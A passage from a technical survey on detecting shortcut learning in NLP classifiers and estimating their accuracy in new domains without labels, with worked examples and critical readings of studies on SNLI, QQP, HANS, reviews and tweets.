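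Detecting a shortcut is also not enough to predict how much accuracy will change in a new domain, or even whether it will rise or fall, because both depend on the pattern's coverage and label rate there. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the classifier relied on the same kind of shortcut in both cases, but inserting the name tied to the right label raised accuracy by 15 points, while inserting a misleading name lowered it by 33 points.

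## Error rates on texts where the rule gives the wrong label

Researchers can create counter-examples to a planted shortcut by inserting its token into texts with the other label. Natural shortcuts also have counter-examples, and held-out labeled data usually includes some. If a classifier relies on a rule, it should make more errors on counter-examples than on supporting examples, which contain the pattern and have the rule's label. Comparing error rates on the two groups links a rule from the training data to measured errors, which DISCO's experiments did not do.

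### Finding patterns with a grammar

Many patterns in sentence pairs concern how the second sentence changes the first, for example by replacing a verb with its opposite. A list of frequent words or phrases can't express such changes, so Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, automatically learned a grammar for each dataset and searched the resulting parse trees for patterns.

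A context-free grammar builds a sentence by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols with other symbols or with words. In a probabilistic grammar, each replacement has a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the tree of replacements. The researchers used 96 symbols with no preset meaning and adjusted the probabilities to make the training sentences as likely as possible, without using the labels. For sentence pairs, they used a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences from one tree. Each branch ends in a pair of aligned words, such as "standing/sitting", or in a word paired with a gap, where one sentence has a word that the other lacks.

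They then found the most likely tree for each training text. Every subtree whose branches all end in words became a feature Z, which is 1 if the text's tree contains it and 0 if not. They scored each feature by its mutual information with the label Y,

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / ( p(y) p(z) ) ],

where the sum runs over both values of Z and all labels. The score is zero if the feature says nothing about the label. Finally, they grouped high-scoring subtrees that had the same top symbol and the same most common label. "Standing/sitting" and "walking/running" ended up in one group, which they named "verb antonym".

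A rule can have high mutual information without being nearly always right, because the score also depends on how common the pattern is. In SNLI, verb antonyms occur in about 1% of the pairs, and 92.6% of those pairs are labeled contradiction. Added function words, such as "to" or "for", occur in about 22% of the pairs, and only 50.5% of those are labeled neutral. If the rest of the pairs with each pattern split evenly between the other two labels, the function words score about twice as high (0.018 against 0.009, using natural logarithms).

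In film reviews, the grammar recovered the numerical ratings that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had studied, along with variants such as "my grade: d". It also showed that negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive ones. The method is slow on sentence pairs because the computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out long pairs, about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora labeled by whether they are paraphrases.

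### Accuracy on supporting examples and counter-examples

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on about 65,000 pairs from each dataset and tested them on validation pairs containing each pattern. The table shows eight of their 18 patterns. The label rate comes from the training pairs, and the other columns give accuracy on the supporting examples and the counter-examples.

| Pattern → label | Label rate | BERT, supporting | BERT, counter | RoBERTa, supporting | RoBERTa, counter |
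|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: verb antonym → contradiction | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% | 98.8% | 66.7% |
| SNLI: subject antonym → contradiction | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% | 97.3% | 76.9% |
| SNLI: added adjective → neutral | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% | 94.2% | 74.1% |
| SNLI: copied verb → entailment | 68.4% | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 83.6% |
| SNLI: definite article → contradiction | 39.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
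| QQP: discussion topic → paraphrase | 82.9% | 98.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| QQP: same question word → paraphrase | 60.3% | 90.3% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 76.9% |
| QQP: deleted word → not a paraphrase | 61.6% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

The discussion-topic pattern covers pairs in which both questions mention a popular subject, such as Donald Trump or the new year. BERT was nearly always right when the questions were paraphrases, but only slightly better than chance when they were not. The deleted-word pattern did not show this gap, although Friedman and colleagues write that it appears for every pattern. BERT did slightly better on the deleted-word pattern's counter-examples, and RoBERTa did equally well on both groups.

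Ranking the 12 SNLI patterns by their label rate in the training data gives almost the same order as ranking them by the size of BERT's gap, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. For the six QQP patterns, the correlation is only 0.49. According to *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), pretrained models can learn from a minority of counter-examples but still fail when there are too few. That would fit these results, since the training data had only 50 counter-examples for verb antonyms but about 8,200 for the deleted-word pattern.

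These gaps have almost no effect on overall SNLI accuracy. Counter-examples to the verb-antonym rule make up less than 0.1% of the training pairs. If they are as rare in a test set, raising BERT's accuracy on them to 99.4% would add about 0.03 points.

Friedman and colleagues also compared each of the grammar's patterns with a simpler one that ignores sentence structure, such as whether "standing" occurs anywhere in the premise and "sitting" anywhere in the hypothesis. For verb antonyms, BERT's gap was 43.8 points with the grammar, 29.6 with the simpler pattern, and 10.5 when they looked only at the hypothesis. The simpler patterns matched more texts but usually tracked BERT's errors less well. On QQP, word pairs worked almost as well as the grammar, with a gap of 40.2 points for discussion topics, compared with 41.5 for the grammar.

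### Small samples, wrong labels and harder texts

The most striking gap is based on very few texts. The validation set was about a quarter the size of the training set, so it should have contained about 12 counter-examples for verb antonyms. The two models' accuracies, 55.6% and 66.7%, are consistent with five and six correct out of nine pairs, or ten and twelve out of 18. If BERT got five of nine right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 21% to 86%. BERT almost certainly did worse on these pairs than on the supporting examples, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

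Labeling mistakes can produce a similar gap even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose a two-label dataset has 1,000 texts with some pattern, and the rule is right for 950 of them. If annotators mislabel 5% of the texts at random, about 48 supporting examples will look like counter-examples, and about 48 real counter-examples will remain. A classifier that always gives the true label would then appear to score 99.7% on the supporting examples and 50% on the counter-examples. Whenever a rule is right much more often than wrong, random mislabeling affects a larger share of the apparent counter-examples than of the apparent supporting examples. Friedman and colleagues do not report checking the labels of their counter-examples.

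Counter-examples can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. A negative review that contains "superb" probably praises something, so its sentiment is less clear than that of an ordinary negative review. A classifier may misjudge it because of other praise in the review rather than the word "superb".

UNMASK's results show that checking a model on counter-examples can lead to false alarms. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, all ten MNLI patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, including four that later edits removing the patterns failed to confirm for RoBERTa. For three of those four, removing the pattern changed RoBERTa's predicted probability by less than 3 points on average, and the change could have been chance. The evidence is less clear for the fourth, the "always" and "never" pattern, which the edits did not confirm for BERT either. The average drop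 was 7.4 points, but the test had only 27 edited pairs and about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the models may still rely on this pattern.

On IMDB, eight patterns passed the counter-example check, including one that looks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". Editing them out changed the predicted probability by only 0.67 points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on these patterns anyway, and tested it on text from other sources. With one common retraining method, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on SST-2, but fell from 91.4% to 90.7% on Yelp reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets. Errors on counter-examples were therefore a poor predictor of what would help on new data.

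### Counter-examples made by editing

Editing an existing text avoids some of these problems because the two versions differ only in the edit. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* did this with planted names.

Friedman and colleagues applied the same idea to three natural patterns in SNLI. They edited validation pairs to add a pattern whose rule would give the wrong label:

| Edit | Rule's label | Correct label | Original pairs | BERT's error rate |
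|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with a more general word, such as "man" with "person" | Entailment | Neutral or contradiction | 389 | 21.8% |
| Add an opposite adjective to a different noun | Contradiction | Neutral | 281 | 71.1% |
| Add an adjective such as "sad" to the subject | Neutral | Contradiction | 1,470 | 45.6% |

In one antonym edit, the premise describes two black dogs splashing on a beach, and the edited hypothesis is "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The colors don't conflict, because black describes the dogs and white describes the ball, but BERT tends to predict contradiction.

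These error rates cover only pairs that BERT had classified correctly before the edit, so the original texts were not too hard for it. The researchers often made several versions of a pair and counted one error if BERT gave the rule's label to any of them, so the rates are per original pair rather than per edited text. If each version had an independent 20% chance of misleading BERT, a pair with five versions would count as an error 67% of the time. The rates therefore can't be used directly to forecast accuracy on ordinary text.

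A smaller, handmade test had better controls. The researchers took ten contradiction pairs with opposite adjectives and simplified them, for example to "a white dog running down a path" and "a black dog running down a path". They then moved the first adjective to another noun, giving "a dog running down a white path", which makes the pair neutral. BERT got only one of the ten new pairs right and called the other nine contradictions. It was right on all 40 control pairs, which included versions with only one of the two adjectives. BERT could evidently handle the sentences, so the combination of opposite adjectives must have caused the errors.

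They also retrained BERT to rely less on the grammar's patterns. The error rate fell from 21.8% to 13.0% for general words and from 45.6% to 29.4% for added adjectives, but only from 71.1% to 68.7% for antonyms. They suggest that the training data contain too few counterexamples to correct the antonym rule.

Smit's (2023) Delft bachelor's thesis, *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining*, tried to turn mined rules into test cases for a fact-checking model. Smit searched FEVER, a large set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, for phrases that occur only in refuted claims or only in supported ones. "Does not have", for example, occurs only in refuted claims. The data therefore contained no counter-examples to these rules. Smit wrote some for ten rules by replacing the phrase with a contrasting one, such as "does have", which should change the correct label.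 He then ran the claims through ExPred, the model that Zhang and colleagues later used to check DISCO's rules.

Smit reports success rates of 60% to 90%, but he defines success as the model answering incorrectly and then discusses the results as if success meant that the prediction changed along with the meaning, which would be the correct answer. The rates could therefore mean either that ExPred failed on most of these claims or that it handled most of them well. The text and the table also attribute the 60% rate to different rules, and the thesis doesn't give the number of test claims per rule. Writing claims from mined rules is still useful for a dataset with no natural counter-examples.

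### Separating spurious words from genuine ones

A developer who wants to test a classifier on counter-examples first has to decide which of its many influential words to examine. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate this choice. For each sentence that contains an influential word, they searched for the most similar context without it and compared the labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. That suggests "refreshing" matters. For "under the direction of Spielberg", the closest match had a different name but was also positive, so the name probably doesn't matter. With labels of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of word w over its N sentences is

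τ = (1/N) Σ ( yₛ − yₛ* ),

where s* is the closest match to sentence s. A close match does not always exist, so the researchers did not rely on τ alone. They combined it with measures such as the similarity of the matches and trained a second classifier to recognize spurious words, using between 113 and 264 words per dataset that people had labeled by hand. It separated spurious from genuine words with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the dataset. When they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another for the same task, the AUC was 0.70 to 0.74. A developer could therefore reuse the labeled words in a new domain, but would get many of the judgments wrong.

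The researchers then removed the words that seemed most spurious from a simple sentiment classifier that adds up a weight for each word. On film reviews, AUC (a measure of how well the classifier separates positive from negative sentences) rose by up to 20% on the counter-examples and fell by about 20% on the supporting examples. Overall performance declined because there were more supporting examples than counter-examples. As in the accuracy formula, relying on a shortcut helps as long as its label rate stays high. A word always adds the same amount to this classifier's score, so a spurious word always pushes counter-examples toward the wrong label. BERT can use context, so its errors are harder to predict from a list of words.

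In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, a different team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), used a second dataset in place of hand-labeled words. They reasoned that "great" should matter to a sentiment classifier everywhere, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. They measured a word's importance by BERT's attention scores, the weights BERT gives words when combining a text into one vector for classification. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset, then ranked words by their score in the first dataset minus their score in the second.

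Some words are specific to a domain but still express an opinion, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. The researchers filtered these out by replacing each candidate with synonyms and dropping it from the list if accuracy barely changed. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list. Three crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they confirmed as spurious.

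| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The words confirmed as spurious for kitchen reviews were mostly products and brands, such as "utensils" and "Cuisinart". Despite the many spurious words, accuracy on kitchen reviews containing them was 99.15%. But this figure combines supporting examples with counter-examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong label. If counter-examples were rare, accuracy on them could be much lower without changing the overall figure much.

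Friedman and colleagues left other domains to future work, but Wang and colleagues tested whether the shortcuts they had found mattered there. They masked the words confirmed as shortcuts, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on reviews from another source.

| Trained on → tested on | Original model | Shortcuts masked in training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → kitchen | 87.43% | 87.72% |
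| SST-2 → electronics | 84.30% | 84.13% |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45% | 72.82% |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22% | 98.60% |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05% | 74.08% |
| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79% | 98.79% |

The kitchen model did almost 28 points worse on film reviews than on kitchen reviews containing the shortcuts, and masking recovered only 1.4 points, probably because "Cuisinart" hardly ever appears in film reviews. Most of the loss must therefore have had other causes. A cross-dataset comparison tends to select such words, because a word can rank low in the second dataset just by being rare there. This makes the comparison better at finding shortcuts the model learned from one source than at predicting how the model will fail on another.

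### Large language models used as classifiers

Larger models still make far more errors when a learned association is reversed. Matton, Picard and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026). In one task, the models read a biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. In the other, they judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the shortcut was an added sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct".

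The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label about 95% of the time, then tested them on data in which it disagreed about 95% of the time. Their theory explains why this should cause errors even in a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. If f*(x) is the probability of label 1 given the relevant content alone, the log-odds of the model's prediction are

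log-odds of f*(x) + log [ P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0) ],

where s is the value of the shortcut and the probabilities come from the training data. With a 95% association between gender and occupation, the second term is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, in one direction or the other. If a biography's content makes the true label 90% likely, its log-odds are 2.20. A misleading gender lowers them to −0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 32%, so the model gets the text wrong. It would be right only if the content alone made the true label more than 95% likely.

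The table gives the average AUROC on the reversed test data. AUROC measures how well a model separates the two labels, and a value below 0.5 is worse than guessing. For the "averaged" columns, the researchers made a version of each text for every value of the shortcut and averaged the model's predictions over these versions.

| Model | Biographies, as written | Biographies, averaged | Math, as written | Math, averaged |
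|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on texts and labels | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.062 | 0.700 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.077 | 0.676 |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.113 | 0.609 |

Unlike the SNLI and QQP comparisons, the averaged columns keep the test texts and their labels the same and change only the gender references or the opinion sentence. The fine-tuned models' AUROC on biographies rises from 0.271 to 0.913, so the shortcut caused most of the errors, not unusually hard texts or wrong labels.

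Without fine-tuning, gender made little difference, but the models still followed the user's opinion about the math solutions. The models were not trained on any task data, so they had not learned this pattern from it, and a method that mines rules from task data, such as DISCO, would have had nothing to search. Developers who use a language model without fine-tuning need to find such patterns by testing the model directly.

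Matton and colleagues can estimate how strongly a model relies on a shortcut by changing the shortcut in unlabeled texts and measuring how far the log-odds move. Their method requires knowing the shortcut in advance and doesn't show whether the association will hold in the new domain. The researchers chose both shortcuts and reversed them almost completely, a much harsher change than most new domains would bring. All six models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026. But a more capable model can stop relying on one shortcut and still rely on a closely related one, as GPT-4 did in the HANS results of Yuan and colleagues.

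## Estimating accuracy in a new domain without labels

A rule identifies a group of texts on which a classifier may fail. A developer who wants to use the classifier in a new domain usually also needs to know what share of all the texts it will get right. A label-free estimate is an estimate of this accuracy made without knowing the texts' true labels. Researchers have worked on such estimates for more than fifteen years, and developers may choose them over warnings based on rules.

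Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about the missing labels. Suppose two websites publish exactly the same posts but define hate speech differently. The classifier makes the same predictions on both sites, so any method that uses only the texts and predictions will give the same estimate for both, which can't be right for both. Some methods assume that accuracy falls as texts become less similar to the training data, and others assume that the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong.

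### Measuring the distance between domains

The oldest methods compare word statistics. According to *Domain Divergences* (2020), a survey of such measures, researchers were using them by 2008 to predict how well parsers would do on new text. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) compared three newer kinds of measure. Its exact figures are dated because its classifiers were LSTMs, but later work still uses the same ideas.

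One measure uses a second classifier that learns to tell whether a text comes from the old domain or the new one. If E is its error rate, the distance between the domains is

PAD = 1 − 2E.

PAD (proxy A-distance) is 0 if the second classifier does no better than guessing and 0.9 if it is wrong 5% of the time. The two domains may differ in ways that don't matter for the task. In newsgroup posts, for example, a "To:" field makes the source obvious but is little help in identifying the content. To give less weight to differences that the task classifier ignores, Elsahar and Gallé also tried a version, PAD*, in which the second classifier's only input is the numbers in the task classifier's last layer.

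Another measure is the drop in the classifier's average confidence from the original domain to the new one. In the third, reverse classification, the researchers train a second classifier on the labels that the original classifier predicts for the new texts, then test it on labeled texts from the original domain. If the predicted labels were poor, the second classifier should do worse than the original.

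Reverse classification can miss errors caused by a shortcut. Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews treats "unpredictable" as praise and labels car reviews accordingly. The second classifier, trained on those labels, learns the same mistake. It still does well when tested on film reviews, where "unpredictable" is praise, so the estimated loss in accuracy is small.

To convert these measures into accuracy estimates, Elsahar and Gallé measured how much accuracy a classifier lost on several other labeled domains and fitted a straight line relating that loss to distance. They then used the line to predict the loss on a new domain. They tested this on 506 pairs of training and test domains, drawn from reviews in 23 domains. Predictions using PAD* were off by 2.15 points on average, compared with 5.2 points for always predicting the average loss. For labeling words with their part of speech,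 the error fell only from 1.06 to 0.88 points. The main drawback is that the method requires labeled texts from other domains, although three such domains were enough for acceptable predictions.

### h-discrepancy

Distance alone is a poor guide when a classifier handles unfamiliar text well, as the model trained on SST-2 did with Yelp reviews. In *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022) proposed the h-discrepancy, a score that depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues later described it as harder to interpret than DISCO's rules.

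Let h be the classifier. The method labels both the training texts and the new texts with h's own predictions, then looks for another classifier g of the same general type whose disagreement with h differs as much as possible between the two sets:

D = max over g of | R_train(g) − R_new(g) |.

R(g) is the share of texts in a set that the classifier h and a second model g label differently. In practice, one trains g to agree with h on the training texts and disagree with it on the new ones. If this fails, h's behavior on the training texts largely determines its behavior on the new ones. If it succeeds, the training texts don't determine how a classifier should label the new ones, and this is when shortcuts cause errors. For example, another model could agree with BERT on nearly all of MNLI and still disagree with it on half of HANS, because MNLI contains few exceptions to the overlap rule.

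Atwell and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers with two labels. Let Δ be the error gap, the absolute difference between h's error rates on the two domains. Let λ be the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier of this type could reach. Averaging over random samples of new texts, written as E[·],

−E[λ] ≤ E[D] − Δ ≤ E[D].

The right half means only that the gap can't be negative. The left half rearranges to Δ ≤ E[D] + E[λ], so if D averages 0.10 and λ averages 0.04, the error rate can't change by more than 14 points. A low D therefore rules out a large change as long as λ is also small, but the error rate may change little even when D is high. Calculating λ requires labels from the new domain. This term is large when the labels of the two domains conflict, as they do for the two websites with different definitions of hate speech.

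The researchers tested D on discourse parsing, here the task of classifying how two passages relate, such as whether one gives the cause of the other. They ran more than 2,400 combinations of training set, test set and classifier, with texts that included news, biomedical articles, TED talks and fiction. Across all combinations, D had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error gap, while the best of four standard measures of the difference between two samples had a correlation of 0.61. D's correlation was 0.77 when the training and test texts came from different distributions.

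They also used regression to study D − Δ, the amount by which the score overestimates the gap. The overestimate grew with D and shrank as λ increased, as the bound allows. So a developer can use D to compare candidate domains, but a D of 0.3 doesn't mean accuracy will fall by 30 points. D also doesn't indicate whether accuracy will fall or rise, because the gap is an absolute value.

### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

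Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, needed labels only from the original domain. They scored how much each new text differs from the training data in three respects.

Vocabulary drift measures how rare a text's content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) are in the training data. For a text with n content words,

vocabulary drift = −(1/n) Σ log P(w),

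where P(w) is the share of word w among all content words in the training data. A text with two content words, one with a share of 1% and the other 0.01%, has a drift of (4.6 + 9.2)/2 = 6.9. Structural drift applies the same idea to sequences of parts of speech, so an unusual sentence structure scores high even if the words are common. Semantic drift compares a word's embeddings in the new text with its embeddings in the training data. It should pick up a word such as "sick", which can mean "ill" in one place and "very cool" in another. But a word can also keep its meaning and change its link to the label, as "unpredictable" does between comedies and brakes.

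A logistic regression then converts the three scores into the probability that the classifier classifies a text correctly, and the average probability over all the new texts is the estimated accuracy. Chang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, split by product category or by year, and on MNLI, split by genre. They compared it with a baseline that assumes no change in accuracy. The errors in points below are calculated from the means, standard deviations and relative errors they report.

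| Data | Actual change in accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Typical error of "no change" | Typical error with the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by product | −1.04 ± 1.02 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Reviews by year | −0.20 ± 0.57 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| MNLI by genre | −1.83 ± 2.91 | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |

The scores helped predict accuracy in all three cases, but accuracy changed little. The experiment does not show how well the method would forecast a loss of 20 or 30 points, which is when a developer would need it most.

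It also shows that a method can rank texts well but estimate accuracy poorly. A distance calculated from the fine-tuned classifier's embeddings was far better than the three scores at ranking individual texts by how likely the classifier was to label them correctly. But for reviews split by year, its accuracy estimates had more than twice the error of assuming that accuracy stayed the same.

### Counting confident predictions

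A simpler method estimates a classifier's accuracy on the new texts as its average confidence on them. If its average confidence is 80%, the estimated accuracy is also 80%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a variant called difference of confidence starts with the accuracy on labeled validation texts and subtracts the drop in average confidence between those texts and the new ones.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts confident predictions instead of averaging them. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe the algorithm in two steps. First, find the threshold t for which

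share of validation texts with confidence above t = accuracy on the validation texts.

Then the estimated accuracy in the new domain is the share of new texts with confidence above the same t.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten validation texts right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60

A threshold of 0.75 leaves eight of them above it. On ten new texts the confidences are:

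0.99, 0.96, 0.94, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55

Six of the ten texts have confidence above the 0.75 threshold, so average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence would give 79%. Difference of confidence would give 72%, because average confidence fell from 86.8% to 79.1%. ATC relies only on the share of texts above the threshold continuing to match the accuracy. The texts below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

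*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the three estimates on image classifiers under 18 test conditions. On average, ATC was off by 8.5 points, average confidence by 12.3 and difference of confidence by 12.7. But on handwritten digits, ATC was off by 10.3 points and the other two by about 2.

The assumption behind ATC is doubtful when a classifier relies on shortcuts. Arora and colleagues found that confidence barely distinguishes HANS examples from MNLI examples, so ATC would probably estimate similar accuracies on both, no matter how many of the HANS counter-examples the classifier gets wrong.

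### Agreement between models

Another approach compares several models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues plotted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar data against how often they did so on new data. For many kinds of shift, the points lay close to a straight line. In these cases, accuracy on familiar data plotted against accuracy on new data followed nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

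For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the familiar texts and 75% of the new ones, and another pair on 94% and 83%. The line through these points is

new = 2 × familiar − 105.

A model with 92% accuracy on familiar texts should then have an accuracy of about 79% on the new ones. (Baek and colleagues rescale the percentages before fitting the line, which this example leaves out.)

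The method fails if the models make the same mistakes, and models trained on the same data may well share a shortcut. BERT was wrong on 43% of the counter-examples to the discussion-topic rule in Friedman and colleagues' question pairs, and RoBERTa on 33%. If BERT also made all of RoBERTa's errors, the two would disagree on only 10% of these pairs. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method that treats the rate of disagreement between models as the error rate. Its average error in their image comparison was 14.9 points, the largest of any method.

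### Ranking cities and product categories

A developer deciding where to spend a labeling budget may only need to know which domains a classifier does worst in. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tests whether label-free methods can rank domains correctly, and is the most direct recent test of this on text.

The experiments used two datasets. GeoOLID contains over 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities, labeled as offensive or not. The other contains 1,000 positive, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 negative Amazon reviews sampled from each of 15 product categories. The classifiers to be assessed were a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a linear model based on word frequencies, and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMa-3.1-8B, prompted with a few labeled examples.

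A second model, the error predictor, then judged whether each prediction was right. RoBERTa and a linear model learned this from the classifier's right and wrong predictions in one city or category. Four language models instead saw a few such predictions in the prompt, then answered "correct" or "error" for each new text and its predicted label. The estimated accuracy for a domain is

1 − (number of predictions judged wrong) / (number of predictions).

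Rammouz and colleagues ranked the held-out domains by this estimate and compared the result with the true ranking, using Spearman's correlation. They repeated this with each city or category as the training domain. They also tested two baselines. The "zero-shot" baseline has GPT-4o-mini label the texts itself and uses its average confidence as the estimate. The "semantic drift" baseline is based on how similar the wording of the predicted label is to the wording of the possible labels. The table gives the average correlations.

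| Method | Tweets, 15 cities | Reviews, 15 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift (baseline) | 0.042 | 0.302 |
| Zero-shot (baseline) | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Linear error predictor | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| RoBERTa error predictor | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini error predictor | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B error predictor | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| Gemma-3-12B error predictor | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B error predictor | 0.314 | −0.139 |

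All four error predictors based on large language models beat both baselines on the tweets, but only LLaMa did on the reviews. The abstract's claim that these predictors produce "stronger and more consistent rank correlations" than the baselines is therefore true only of the tweets. On the reviews, the other three had slightly negative average correlations, worse than both baselines and worse than a linear model that counts word pairs. LLaMa's correlations there ranged from 0.005 when the training category was software to 0.588 when it was gift cards. Gemma was the best method on tweets but did not work on reviews, so a developer could not have used the results on one dataset to choose a method for the other.

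Rammouz and colleagues explain this by the spread of the true accuracies. Accuracy averaged 70% across product categories, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, and 81% across cities, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. When many domains have almost the same accuracy, a small error in an estimate changes their order. Sampling error also matters more. If an accuracy of 70% is measured on 3,000 reviews, its standard error is about 0.8 points, so part of the "true" order of the categories is itself noise.

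To test this explanation, the researchers added artificial errors to widen the differences between domains. Under conditions like those of the tweets, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. They were more stable when errors were added only to texts that the error predictor had already flagged. But that version assumes that the predictor flags the right texts, which a developer would need to check.

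The narrow spread can't be the whole explanation, because every method was tested on the same reviews and some did clearly better than others. It is hard to say how much better. With 14 held-out domains, a single rank correlation has to exceed about 0.54 to differ from chance at the usual 5% level, and both LLaMa's 0.392 and semantic drift's 0.302 fall short. Averaging over 15 training categories helps less than it may seem, since any two runs share 13 of their 14 test categories.

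The study's semantic drift baseline compares labels rather than texts, and it differs from Chang and colleagues' measure of the same name. Taken literally, its formula gives the maximum score whenever the predicted label is one of the allowed labels, so it is unclear why the scores differed between domains. The study therefore doesn't show that error predictors rank domains better than vocabulary or structural drift.

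An error predictor can also rank domains well but judge single predictions poorly. On the tweets, LLaMa's judgments were right 64% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right about 81% of the time, the classifiers' average accuracy. The linear predictor's judgments were right 83% of the time, but it ranked the cities much worse. A predictor can flag far too many tweets in every city and still flag the most where the classifier does worst. Its accuracy estimates would then be much too low, and the correlations would not show this. The study supports using LLaMa or Gemma to choose which city's tweets to label first, but not to estimate the classifier's accuracy there.

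### Newer estimators and an outside opinion

Elsahar and Gallé had to fit a new line for each classifier. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to avoid this with an estimator that works for classifiers it was not trained on. The estimator summarizes a classifier's behavior on its training data and on the new data, and a learned function converts the difference into an estimate of performance. The formulation is not specific to text or images.

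The other recent results concern images. Deng and colleagues point out that a model can be confident and still fail by predicting only a few of the classes. They therefore combine confidence with dispersity, which measures how evenly the model's predictions are spread across the classes. On several image datasets, the combined measures generally followed accuracy more closely than confidence alone.

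This could help with some shortcuts in text. BERT labeled roughly nine in ten HANS pairs as entailment, although only half of them are. A measure of dispersity would detect this imbalance even if the model were confident in every prediction. But it would detect the same imbalance in a new domain where nine in ten pairs really are entailments, and Deng and colleagues warn that the combined measures may be less reliable when class sizes are very unequal.

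The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues also introduces a method of its own, FRAP, which brings in a second opinion from CLIP, a general model trained to match images with descriptions. FRAP first adjusts CLIP's probabilities so that they are on a similar scale to the classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. The score for an image is

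s = Σ p(j) q(j),

where p(j) is the classifier's probability for class j and q(j) is the averaged one. If the classifier gives two classes 0.8 and 0.2, and CLIP gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.65. If CLIP prefers the other class, with 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to 0.54. Finally, FRAP applies a threshold to the scores, as ATC does to confidence.

FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next best method, and FRAP was the most accurate method in only 6 of the 18 conditions. Replacing CLIP's probabilities with random ones raised the average error to only 8.10, slightly less than ATC's, so most of the estimate's accuracy doesn't come from the information CLIP provides.

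Still, consulting a model trained on different data addresses a weakness of the other methods, because that model may not share the classifier's shortcut. Li and colleagues leave applying this to language for future work. Rammouz and colleagues used language models in a similar way to judge tweets and reviews, with mixed success.

### Monitoring how often rules fire

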